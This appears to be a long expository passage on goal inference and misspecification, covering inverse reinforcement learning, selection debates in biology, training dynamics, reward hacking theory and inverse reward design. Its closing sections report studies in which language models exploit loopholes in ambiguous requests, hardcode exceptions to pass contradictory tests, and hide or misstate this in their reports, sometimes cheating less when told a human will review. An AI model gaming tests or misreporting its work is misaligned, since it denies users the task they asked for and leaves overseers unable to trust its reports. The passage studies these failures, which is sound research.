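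Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that two environments can be enough. They assume that the agent chooses at random but favours better actions, so that the probability of action a in state s is

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ).

Here, V(s) is the value of the state and λ measures how random the agent is. For any function v of the states, the reward

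f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

produces exactly the observed policy. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward consists of 40 numbers, but the policy provides only 30 independent ones, since the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The other 10 are the values v(s), which the observer can choose freely.

A goal can be hard to infer from behaviour because a person may choose an action for its own sake or for what it leads to. Someone who walks down a corridor may enjoy the paintings there or want to reach the office at the end. A person with the same tastes who cares only about the next minute would still go to see the paintings but wouldn't set out for a distant office. Comparing a patient agent with an impatient one can therefore separate the two explanations. Comparing agents in buildings where the corridor leads to different places can also separate them.

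Let γ₁ and γ₂ be the two discount factors, and let E₁ and E₂ be the averages over next states in the two environments. An error in the reward can go unnoticed in both only if we can write it in two ways:

w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(s′)] = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(s′)] for every state s and action a.

If this equation holds only when w₁ or w₂ is constant, the error is constant too, and the observer knows the reward up to an added constant. This usually happens when the actions differ enough in where they lead. Several other conditions must also hold:

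- both agents have the same reward;
- both choose actions according to the formula above, with a known λ;
- the observer knows the discount factors, the effects of every action, and both policies in every state.

Cao and colleagues warn that if the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three experts, and to two experts who differ only in their discount factors.

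Recent work has refined these results without removing the basic limit. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis to continuous states and actions. With one starting distribution and one set of dynamics, the data still can't rule out potential-based shaping or changes to the reward for events that have zero probability. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no statistical method can distinguish the competing rewards from expert behaviour alone, because they predict exactly the same data. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to select one of the rewards that fit, and studies how accurately an observer can estimate it. The rule makes the estimate well defined, but it isn't evidence that the agent has that reward.

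For the delivery robot, recordings from a second office help only if Dana sits somewhere other than desk 4 there. Otherwise, the recordings from both offices fit the desk-seeker's reward and the Dana-seeker's reward equally well.

### Demonstrators who make mistakes

All these results assume that the demonstrator acts optimally or departs from optimal behaviour in a known way. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer without that assumption. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a *planner*, which turns a reward into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skills, habits and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

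Many pairs produce the same policy. If the manager demonstrates the delivery by taking the left corridor to Dana at desk 4, all of these explanations fit:

| What the manager wants | How the manager chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Dana to have the parcel | Plans fairly well, with a few bad habits |
| Nothing | Follows this routine whatever the goal |
| To make exactly these movements | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
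| To avoid making exactly these movements | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Dana not to have the parcel | Plans as in the first row, but always for the opposite of what the manager wants |

Observing the manager in more environments can't show which explanation is right, because each explanation can also account for whatever the manager would do there. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an agent that doesn't know the true reward risks a large loss. Whatever policy it adopts, there is some reward for which its loss is at least half the largest possible.

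Armstrong and Mindermann argue that most of the rows above, though they look contrived, are among the simplest explanations, so preferring simplicity does not rule them out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any pair that explains the policy contains enough information to compute it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three explanations in the middle of the table need only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are close to the minimum. A realistic explanation must also specify the manager's biases and their strengths.

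Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner turns the first explanation into the last. Reversing them again restores the first explanation, so neither can be much simpler than the other. The programming language determines which is slightly shorter.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are simple in any reasonable programming language. They conjecture that the realistic explanation is more complex, and support this with evidence that people disagree about what is rational and change their minds when the order of the questions changes. But even if the conjecture is false, the explanation with reversed signs is enough to cause trouble.

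All learning from examples needs some assumption beyond the data, as the "grue" example showed. Someone who expects emeralds to be grue will eventually see a green one and have to think again, but here the observer already predicts everything the manager would do, so no further behaviour can expose the mistake.

### Assumptions, teachers and questions

People infer one another's goals and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these *normative assumptions* and suggest building a small set of them into the observer. This seems right, since their argument shows that the observer needs assumptions but doesn't show that good ones are hard to find.

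Cao and colleagues' formula makes the usual assumption that people make mistakes at random and make worse mistakes less often. This assumption works badly when the mistakes are systematic. Suppose the manager takes the left corridor nine times out of ten purely from habit. With λ = 1, the formula implies that the left corridor is better by log 9, or about 2.2. If the reward for Dana taking the parcel is 1, that is more than the whole delivery is worth. More recordings would make the observer more confident in this wrong conclusion.

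Armstrong and Mindermann cite work from 2015 that modelled particular biases, such as planning only a short way ahead, and inferred them together with people's preferences. They also describe a more flexible approach that starts by assuming mistakes are random, then adjusts the model of the planner to fit the behaviour. Such models can handle errors that their designers thought of, or errors close to those assumed at the start, but may still treat an unexpected habit as a preference.

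A teacher can make the inference easier by choosing informative examples, but has to guess which wrong idea the learner might have. For example, a manager who realises that the robot may be learning about desk 4 can ask Dana to sit somewhere else for a few runs. In the robot experiments that *Causal Machine Learning* describes, learners needed less data when the demonstrators were trying to teach, but this didn't prevent causal confusion.

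Amin, Jiang and Singh proposed in 2017 that an agent carry out a series of tasks for a person, who demonstrates the right behaviour whenever the agent's choice is surprising. The agent tries to keep the number of surprises low. The person only has to give demonstrations for cases the agent gets wrong, but each lesson comes after a mistake, which is more acceptable in handling parcels than in surgery.

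The observer can also ask people which of two pieces of behaviour they prefer. Skalse and colleagues proved that with unlimited comparisons between parts of runs, the observer can find the exact reward for every move that is possible in the environment. The result requires people to make mistakes in exactly the way the model assumes. If they choose wrongly more often when the options are close in value, the observer can use the error rate to work out how far apart the options are. Perfectly consistent answers give only an order, and knowing that somebody prefers A to B and B to C doesn't tell us whether they would give up B for an even chance of A or C.

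Answers to questions are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to them. A manager who says "I want Dana to have the parcel" might be lying or confused, and the robot has to assume that the manager is neither, which is usually safe when the request is about a parcel. If the robot asks what to do when Dana is on leave, the manager may never have thought about it, and the answer could depend on how the robot words the question.

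## Whether training can favour one of two goals that earn equal reward

A thousand deliveries to Dana at desk 4 earn the desk-seeker and the Dana-seeker 1,000 points each. It is tempting to conclude that training can't produce one of them rather than the other, except by luck. The argument has two premises:

1. Training changes a learner only through the rewards it earns.
2. Two goals that call for the same behaviour in training earn the same reward.

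Therefore, training can't favour either goal. Philosophers of biology have long disagreed about a very similar argument, with natural selection in place of training.

### Fodor's argument about natural selection

Suppose that every small black dot near a pond is a fly. A frog that snaps at black dots then eats exactly as well as a frog that snaps at flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, used this example to argue that natural selection can't explain why creatures have the traits they do:

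1. Such an explanation has to say that there was selection *for* a trait, and not for another trait that always accompanied it.
2. Whether that is true depends on what would have happened if the two traits had come apart.
3. Only two things could settle that: the intentions of somebody who does the selecting, or laws about which traits win.
4. Nobody does the selecting, and there are no such laws.

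A plant breeder's intentions could settle which of two linked traits she is selecting for. If Granny picks the zinnias that sell best, she is selecting for price and not for big roots, even if the best sellers always have the biggest roots. She would still pick the best sellers if their roots were small. Fodor thinks laws can't settle the question, because success depends too much on circumstances. For example, being green helps a creature hide only if its background is green too.

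Fodor also compared selection to learning, writing that what is selected for is "a lot like" what is reinforced. Mental states with different contents can cause the same behaviour, so we can't distinguish them by their consequences for reinforcement.

### Selection of and selection for

Elliott Sober had already drawn the distinction that Fodor's argument needs in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), where he explained it with a child's toy. The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls of different sizes and a stack of discs whose holes get smaller from top to bottom. When the toy is shaken, the smallest balls end up at the bottom. Suppose all the smallest balls are green and no others are. Shaking the toy then selects green balls, but it selects them for their size.

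Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, gives the biological definitions:

- There is *selection of* a trait if individuals with the trait are fitter on average than individuals without it.
- There is *selection for* a trait if having the trait causes organisms to survive and reproduce better.

Fodor accepts that the way the toy works settles which property matters, though he adds that real selection involves competition and the toy would sort a single ball just as well. Sober replies that if a mechanism can settle this in a toy, mechanisms in nature can too, so intentions and laws aren't the only things that could settle it. He also thinks there are laws, provided they mention the circumstances. His example, in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010), is Ronald Fisher's model of sex ratios. If a population mates at random, sons and daughters take equal resources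 to raise, and there are more males than females, selection will favour producing daughters.

By then, Fodor had written a book on the subject with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. They agreed that an experimenter can find out whether the whisky or the ice makes a drinker tipsy, but denied that natural selection can separate traits in this way. Sober replies with the example of the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Biologists could muffle the noise, or stop the pumping and keep the noise, and see which change harmed the animal. Running the experiment takes a mind, but the causal fact it reveals would hold even if nobody ran it. This seems right, and it defeats Fodor's argument as a general objection to the idea of "selection for" a trait.

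Sober's distinction is less help to the office manager. The robot gets its reward when Dana takes the parcel, so in Sober's sense the training selects for reaching Dana, and reaching desk 4 merely goes along with it. But a robot that seeks desk 4 also gets the parcel to Dana on every run, so it earns the same reward as one that seeks Dana, just as the green balls still reach the bottom of the toy. The manager can therefore know what caused the reward without knowing what the robot is looking for.

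### Flies or small, dark, moving things

The same gap appears in real frogs. *A system for detecting an accessible bug* quotes Jerome Lettvin and colleagues (1959), who describe nerve fibres in the frog's eye that respond best when a small dark object enters the field of view, stops, and then moves about intermittently. The fibres do not respond to a moving background alone. Lettvin's team were tempted to call them "bug perceivers".

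Many philosophers think that what a mental state is about depends on its biological function, and they disagree about what these fibres detect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets out the main positions:

- Fodor objected that if flies and small, dark, moving things always coincide, we can describe the detector's function either way. The choice matters because a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake only if the detector is for flies.
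- Ruth Millikan looks at the system that uses the signal. Snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them, so the signal means "frog food".
- Karen Neander looks at the system that produces the signal. A frog's eye doesn't react to nutritional value, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that frogs never had. The signal therefore means something small, dark and moving.

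On Neander's account, a frog can still make mistakes. A brain-damaged frog, for instance, may snap at an experimenter's hand.

The fact that "selection for" is causal doesn't settle the matter, because detecting small, dark, moving things and swallowing something nutritious both helped cause the frog's success. Marc Artiga makes the same point about dragonflies and mosquitoes in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, and reports a consensus that no proposed solution is convincing. Withrington (2024) has since offered another version of the theory in *Frogs recognize prey*. *How Frogs See the World* suggests judging the theories by how well they fit scientific explanations of animal behaviour rather than by intuition.

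Paul Pietroski illustrates the problem with imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation lets some kimu see red, which they enjoy so much that they climb a hill every morning to look at red things. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, their perception of red means that there are no snorf nearby, and Millikan accepts this implication. But if somebody planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, these kimu would eagerly walk over to it.

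We can predict that walk only if we know what the kimu react to, which Neander's approach requires us to identify. Millikan's approach gives a standard by which the walk is a mistake. The manager needs both. The reward depended on Dana having the parcel, but the robot may be reacting to desk 4.

### Where the argument fails for neural networks

The premise about equal reward is nearly true by definition, but it requires the two goals to agree in every situation in training, including those the learner reaches by accident. If Dana had spent one of the thousand runs at the printer, the desk-seeker would have earned the reward in only 999 of them.

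The premise that training acts only through reward is the weaker one. In a standard method of reinforcement learning, the change to a network's parameters θ is proportional to the average of

R × ∇ log π(a|s).

R is the reward, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which to move the parameters so that action a becomes more likely in situation s. That direction depends on the current parameters and on how the network is built. Training can therefore change two networks in different ways even if they choose the same actions with the same probabilities and earn the same rewards.

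A robot with two parameters is enough to show this. It has to turn left or right, and its sensors give it two signals, one for the side on which desk 4 lies and one for the side on which Dana is. Left counts as positive and right as negative. The desk signal has a strength of 2 and the Dana signal a strength of 1, so the robot's output is

2u × (side of the desk) + v × (side of Dana).

The correct output is 1 for left and −1 for right, and the reward falls with the square of the error. In training, Dana is always at the desk, so all parameters with 2u + v = 1 earn the highest possible reward. Which of them the robot ends up with depends on where it starts:

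| | Starts at u = 0, v = 0 | Starts at u = 0, v = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| After training | u = 0.4, v = 0.2 | u = 0, v = 1 |
| Output in training when both are on the left | 1 | 1 |
| Output when the desk is on the left and Dana on the right | 0.6, so it turns towards the desk | −1, so it turns towards Dana |

When training starts from zero, each update changes u twice as much as v because the desk signal is twice as strong. The other robot already gives the correct output, so training doesn't change it. If the Dana signal had been stronger, training from zero would have produced a robot that seeks Dana.

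Large networks also favour some solutions over others. *Simplicity bias* is their tendency to learn the simplest pattern that fits the training data, even when other patterns fit equally well. Harshay Shah and colleagues demonstrated it in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), using images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. A zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck, so a network could score perfectly in training using either half. The networks consistently learned to use the digits. When the experimenters swapped the digits at random, accuracy fell to about chance, but swapping the vehicles made almost no difference.

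This bias helps to explain *shortcut learning*, in which a network adopts a rule that works on standard tests but fails under other conditions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to tell stars from moons using images in which each shape appeared only in certain corners. The network learned to classify the shapes by their location, so it misclassified those that appeared elsewhere. More recent examples include the robot arms that reached for a bottle's old position in 2025 and the video-game agent that ran past the coin.

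Simplicity bias can also favour the intended goal over the proxy. A rule for addition may be simpler than a table of memorised sums, in which case the bias helps the learner find the rule its teacher intended. What counts as simple also depends on the network. The robot can easily store the position of desk 4, but recognising Dana takes a lot of visual processing unless the robot already has a face-recognition system from earlier training.

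### When the likelier policy wins

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analysed a learner simple enough to show exactly when the equal-reward argument holds. The learner is a mixture of fixed policies. It follows policy i with probability wᵢ, and training can change these weights but not the policies themselves. Each weight comes from an adjustable score ηᵢ:

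wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / (exp(η₁) + exp(η₂) + …).

Let rᵢ be the average reward that policy i earns in training, R̄ the average reward of the whole mixture, and r* the reward of the best policy. If training follows the gradient of the average reward in very small steps, then each score changes at the rate

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − R̄).

A policy's score therefore rises if the policy earns more than the average, and it rises faster if the learner already uses the policy often. Barzdukas and colleagues proved two consequences, assuming that the policies don't all earn the same:

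- The weight of every policy that earns less than r* shrinks towards zero.
- If two policies both earn r*, the one that started with the larger weight keeps gaining on the other.

The second result follows from the formula for the scores. The logarithm of wᵢ/wⱼ equals ηᵢ − ηⱼ, so if policies i and j both earn r*, it changes at the rate

wᵢ(r* − R̄) − wⱼ(r* − R̄) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)(r* − R̄).

This is positive as long as policy i is the likelier one and some inferior policy is still holding the average below r*.

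If the mixture contains only a desk-seeker and a Dana-seeker, R̄ equals r* from the start, and nothing changes. The equal-reward argument is then exactly right. But suppose that the robot starts out as a desk-seeker on 50% of runs and a Dana-seeker on 30%, and drops the parcel in the corridor on the other 20%. Solving the equations gives these weights as training goes on:

| Desk-seeker (reward 1) | Dana-seeker (reward 1) | Parcel-dropper (reward 0) |
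|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.000007 |

The Dana-seeker's weight rises slightly at first, because both successful policies take weight from the parcel-dropper. The Dana-seeker then loses nearly all its weight to the desk-seeker, although it never makes a mistake.

Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether two equally good policies can both keep a share for ever. Their equations rule this out if one starts ahead. The rates of change of all the scores add up to R̄ − R̄ = 0, so the sum of the scores is constant. The parcel-dropper's score falls without limit, so at least one of the others must rise without limit. For two equally rewarded policies, the formula for the rates implies that exp(−ηⱼ) − exp(−ηᵢ) is also constant. This difference would shrink to zero if both scores rose without limit, so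 only the leader's score can. But the process becomes very slow, so a real training run might stop while the Dana-seeker still had a substantial share.

The result also depends on the update rule. *Natural gradient* adjusts each step for how much it changes the policy's probabilities. This keeps the ratio between equally rewarded policies the same, so the desk-seeker ends with 62.5% and the Dana-seeker with 37.5%. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that the weights then follow the replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection. The equal-reward argument therefore holds for this model of selection but not for ordinary gradient ascent. Real training is more complicated than either, because it changes the policies themselves and estimates their rewards from limited samples.

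### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues also built such a mixture in a small language model, Gemma 3 1B. They put the label A or B in front of each of a set of multiple-choice science questions, then trained the model to imitate two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. Each answer begins with the character's name, so the experimenters could see which policy the model was following. After this training, the model chose each name about half the time.

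Next, they used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only, rewarding correct answers but not the name. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65, and its accuracy on the same kind of question labelled B fell from 0.40 to 0. Training on B instead had the opposite effect. The model hadn't lost the ability to answer, since the questions differed only in their labels.

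The pattern held under several changes to the set-up. With a 27-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 46% to 92% on the trained label and fell from 44% to 0% on the other. In another version, the two policies differed in whether the model reasoned in English or Chinese before answering. Rewarding correct answers on B, where only the Chinese-reasoning policy answered, raised the share of Chinese reasoning on A from 40% to 95%, and correct answers on A fell from 55% to 11%.

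These experiments show that training can make behaviour worse outside the training set, but they don't test the equal-reward argument, because Bob earns nothing on questions labelled A. They are also highly artificial, since the experimenters deliberately put both policies into the model, and ordinary training might never produce such a neat pair. Barzdukas and colleagues present the results as proof that this kind of failure can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does.

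Another of their experiments does include a tie. They labelled questions with years and trained a model on examples from three policies, which answer questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refuse later ones. The 2024 policy supplied 80% of the examples, the 2025 policy 15% and the 2026 policy 5%. They then rewarded correct answers to questions from 2025, which the 2025 and 2026 policies both answer. The 2025 policy, which was more likely at the start, reached 81%. It would have reached 75% if the two had kept their original ratio of three to one, so the result fits the proposition but is too close to 75% to confirm it.

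Further training on questions from 2026 broke the tie, because only the 2026 policy earned a reward, and that policy rose to 96%. Accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero because none of the three policies answered them, which left nothing to reward. A developer who wants training to favour a particular goal may therefore have to make that goal likely before the rewards begin, for instance with documents that change what a model learns from identical data.

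## When the stated reward or instruction differs from the purpose

A reward of 1 for each parcel that Dana takes expresses what the manager wants, but giving that reward requires a camera and software that recognises Dana. A manager in a hurry might instead put a pressure sensor in desk 4 and give a reward of 1 whenever a parcel lands on it. This would be *reward misspecification*, in which a written reward or instruction fails to express the intended goal.

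### One question to ask about a failure

Suppose Dana moves to desk 9 and the trained robot leaves her parcel on desk 4. If the reward, as written, would give this behaviour a high score, the reward was misspecified. If it would not, and the robot competently went to the wrong desk, the failure is goal misgeneralisation.

| Written reward | Score for leaving the parcel at desk 4 | Score for taking it to Dana at desk 9 | Why the robot goes to desk 4 |
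|---|---|---|---|
| 1 when a parcel lands on desk 4 | 1 | 0 | Reward misspecification |
| 1 when Dana takes the parcel | 0 | 1 | Goal misgeneralisation |

Each reward totals 1,000 over the thousand training runs, so the robots in the two rows could be identical. Replacing the sensor with a camera may therefore not help unless Dana also changes desks during training.

The answer is less clear when the goal appears in more than one place. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave language models small programming tasks, such as checking whether a phrase is a palindrome. The description of that task required the program to ignore case and punctuation, but one of the five tests passed only if the program rejected "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Ozer and Nti told the models to follow the description and leave the test file alone, and also that a task counts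 as accepted when all the tests pass. A program that treats this one phrase as an exception passes all five tests but contradicts the description.

The answer depends on what we mean by the specification. If we mean the rule about acceptance, that program scores perfectly and the specification is at fault. If we mean the written description, the model disobeyed a correct instruction. We could also mean the reward that originally trained the model, which outsiders seldom know. If that reward depended on passing tests, similar exceptions may have scored well in training.

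### When a higher score can mean a worse result

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to train on a written reward that differs from the true one. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two rewards. The pair is *hackable* if the available policies include some π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

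Switching from π to π′ raises the score under one reward and lowers it under the other. If no two policies have this property, the pair of rewards is *unhackable*.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The numbers below are the rewards for cleaning each room, in that order.

| True reward | Written reward | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
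| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone outscores the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the attic and bedroom together outscore the kitchen |

An owner can sometimes leave out a room or round off the numbers without harm, but it is hard to tell in advance when this is safe. The table also assumes that the robot cleans the same rooms every day. If it can choose at random, even the first pair of rewards is hackable:

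| What the robot does | Written reward (1, 1, 0) | True reward (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans only the attic every day | 1 | 1 |
| Cleans the whole house on 40% of days and nothing on the rest | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The first robot scores higher on the written reward, but the owner is better off with the second. The same would be true if the second robot cleaned the whole house anywhere between 33⅓ and 50 percent of the time. Cleaning only the attic is worth as much as cleaning the whole house a third of the time under the true reward, and half the time under the written one.

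This reasoning works for any two rewards. If the pair is unhackable and neither reward is constant, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Under each reward, every other policy is worth the same as some lottery between the best and the worst. If the odds for a policy differed between the two rewards, a lottery with odds in between would be better than that policy under one reward and worse under the other. Unhackability rules this out, so the odds must be the same for every policy, and both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

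Skalse and colleagues proved, with a different argument, that the conclusion also holds for policies that choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Over all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if one gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies identically.

The result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly the best under the written reward, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because it covers any set that includes all small adjustments to some policy. But for any true reward and any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, some other reward is unhackable without being constant or equivalent to the true reward. We can find one by changing the true reward gradually and stopping where two policies tie, just before their ranking would reverse. This shows only that a safe written reward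 exists, and the owner may have written a different one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers just two policies, the best one under a repaired reward and a reference policy. Being unhackable over this set means only that the repaired reward does not rank the two in the wrong order.

A hackable reward doesn't always lead to bad behaviour. The definition is symmetric, so a dishwashing robot's reward would count as hackable because some policy neglects the dishes and solves climate change. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, and that training is very unlikely to come across such a policy. They also cite 2022 experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who deliberately wrote imperfect rewards for nine settings and found that training on them led to reward hacking in five. The theorem therefore can't be used to estimate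 how often training goes wrong. But it does show that we can't write a simple reward for a narrow task and assume that a higher score will never conflict with anything else we care about.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

A robot could allow for mistakes in its reward if it knew how the reward came to be written. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. They assume that designers think about particular training situations and tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in them. The robot then reasons as follows:

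1. List the rewards that the designer might really have in mind, with a starting probability for each.
2. For every reward that the designer could have written, work out how the robot would behave in the training environment.
3. For each possible true reward, calculate how good that behaviour would be. The probability that the designer writes a given reward is proportional to exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour), where β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards.
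4. Use Bayes' rule to find how probable each true reward is, given the one the designer wrote.
5. Choose actions that do well even under the least favourable of the true rewards that remain plausible.

Suppose the delivery robot starts with a 50% probability that the purpose is "Dana has the parcel" and a 50% probability that it is "the parcel is at desk 4". The manager could have written a reward for either and wrote the one about the desk. If Dana never left desk 4 in training, both rewards would have produced the same deliveries, so the manager's choice gives no evidence for either purpose and the probabilities don't change.

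Now suppose there were ten training runs, and Dana sat at desk 9 in one of them. A manager who wanted Dana to have the parcel would have got nine good deliveries from the desk reward and ten from the other reward. With β = 1, the probability that the manager cares about the desk rises to e/(1 + e), about 73%. The same written reward is better evidence of the designer's purpose when the designer had a reason to notice a mistake.

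Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated landscape. A designer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, but she forgets that there might be lava. Lava covers 5% of the test maps, and a robot that takes her reward literally may drive through it. With the method, the robot reasons about her choice of reward. It infers that any score for lava would have led to the same behaviour in training, so it can't trust the score she wrote and drives around the lava.

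In a second test, two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about some new squares, which only one of them identified as the target. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors detected. It also learned to avoid lava without a label for it, using only 50 numbers that described each square. But all the methods did much worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier whose only possible outputs were "dirt", "grass" and "target".

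The drawback of caution is that the robot avoids a pot of gold Alice forgot to mention as readily as it avoids lava. Caution may also leave the robot with no good option. If Dana has moved, delivering to either desk is worthless under one of the two possible rewards, so the robot would do better to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect asking such questions to be important.

The robot's list must also include a reward close to the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the list can include rewards the designer could not have written, but someone still has to supply the list. One approximation treats the written reward as a set of demonstrations in the training environment and applies inverse reinforcement learning to them. The method therefore has some of the same problems as inferring goals from behaviour, including dependence on a model of how people make mistakes.

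### Requests with more than one reading

Language models have learned about what people mean from a vast amount of text, so they may be able to guess the purpose of an instruction without a list of possible rewards. They may also guess it correctly and still do something else. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested for both by giving models a goal that conflicted with a user's ambiguous request and separately asking them what the user wanted.

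In the first experiment, each model had to keep as many objects as possible while complying with a user who asked for "some" of them. Llama-3.1-70B gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, even when it had 10,000. When asked whether the user wanted one object or more than one, it answered "more than one" every time. Most of the other models also answered this question correctly, but many of them gave away more.

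The second experiment used rules of the form "A and B or C", which can be read in two ways. In a card game, the larger models could identify that their opponent would want them to score fewer points, and several tended to pick whichever reading gave them more points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this most often, though far from always. Choi and colleagues also paired each rule with a version with the payoffs swapped, so a model that always read the rule the same way would have gained nothing on average.

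A parallel test about tax is harder to interpret. Llama-3.1-70B gave the higher payment as the government's preference in only 7% of cases, and some models generated arguments that high rates reduce revenue. On that assumption, a low payment need not go against the government's wishes.

In the third experiment, Choi and colleagues used 36 stories written for research on people. In one, somebody asks a worker to put "some paper" in the printer, and the worker can comply, refuse or use a loophole by adding a single sheet. The models that had given away one object also tended to choose the loophole in these stories. People take account of whether the request comes from a boss or a subordinate, but the models' choices did not vary consistently with this.

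Misunderstanding the request can't explain the results for "some" or for the card game. But the conflicting goal came from the experimenters, who had told the models to keep the objects or maximise their points. A model that gives away one ring is following one person's instruction at the expense of another's. These experiments therefore show that models can recognise an intention and act against it, but they give little evidence of how often models would do so without a competing instruction.

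### Tests that contradict the instructions

Coding tasks are closer to ordinary use. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses 103 hard programming problems and 349 repairs to real software, each in two impossible versions. One version changes the expected answer in a single test, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. A program can therefore pass all the tests only by violating the instructions.

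Under the strictest instructions, which told models to stop and explain any faulty test, GPT-5 passed 76% of the repair tasks with one changed answer, but only 2.9% of the equivalent programming problems. Some of the repair figures should be treated with caution, because *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that the benchmark's changes had broken the test files in 54 of 348 repair tasks of the first kind and 66 of 348 of the second.

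The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often models cheated. On programming problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under looser instructions and 1% under the strictest. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from over 85% to 33%. The loosest instructions asked the model to follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible. On repair tasks with contradictory tests, giving GPT-5 a way to hand the task back to a human cut its cheating rate from 54% to 9%, but this helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

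A pass doesn't show whether the model noticed the conflict. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 justified following a faulty test as "backward compatibility", and Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had misunderstood the task. To investigate this, Ozer and Nti had two language models, Grok 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol, read the agents' reasoning and final reports. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the agents, but neither reader was shown which model had produced each text. Each agent made 120 attempts at tasks like the one about palindromes.

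| Model | Attempts with cheating, out of 120 | Cheating attempts in which the report clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

In 454 of the 467 cheating attempts (97%), the agent recognised in its reasoning that the test conflicted with the description. In about a third, it described its own solution as a hack, hardcoding or cheating. So the models' cheating was rarely due to overlooking the contradiction.

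It may still have been unclear to the models which instruction the user cared about more. Ozer and Nti ran the tasks again with two added sentences, one saying that the description takes priority over a conflicting test and the other saying that reporting a conflict is an acceptable outcome. No model cheated in any of the 280 attempts, 200 of which came from the five models that had cheated before. If those models had been trying only to pass the tests, they would have kept cheating.

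But uncertainty doesn't explain why so many models didn't mention the conflict between the tests and the description. An agent that believes the user wants the tests to pass has no reason to hide how it passed them. Kimi K3 usually explained what it had done and asked for a correction to the test, which fits an honest guess about priorities. Gemini 3.6 Flash never explained the conflict clearly, and in 64 attempts its report stated or implied that the code followed the description. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 97% of attempts, but in 75% when a note said that a human would review its changes. The note didn't say what the user wanted, so the difference suggests that something besides the user's wishes affected its choice.

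Later studies suggest that the problem is common but not inevitable. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined five sets of agent tasks and found that confirmed violations generally rose from one model release to the next, then fell with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers ten kinds of task, still found frequent cheating among leading models.

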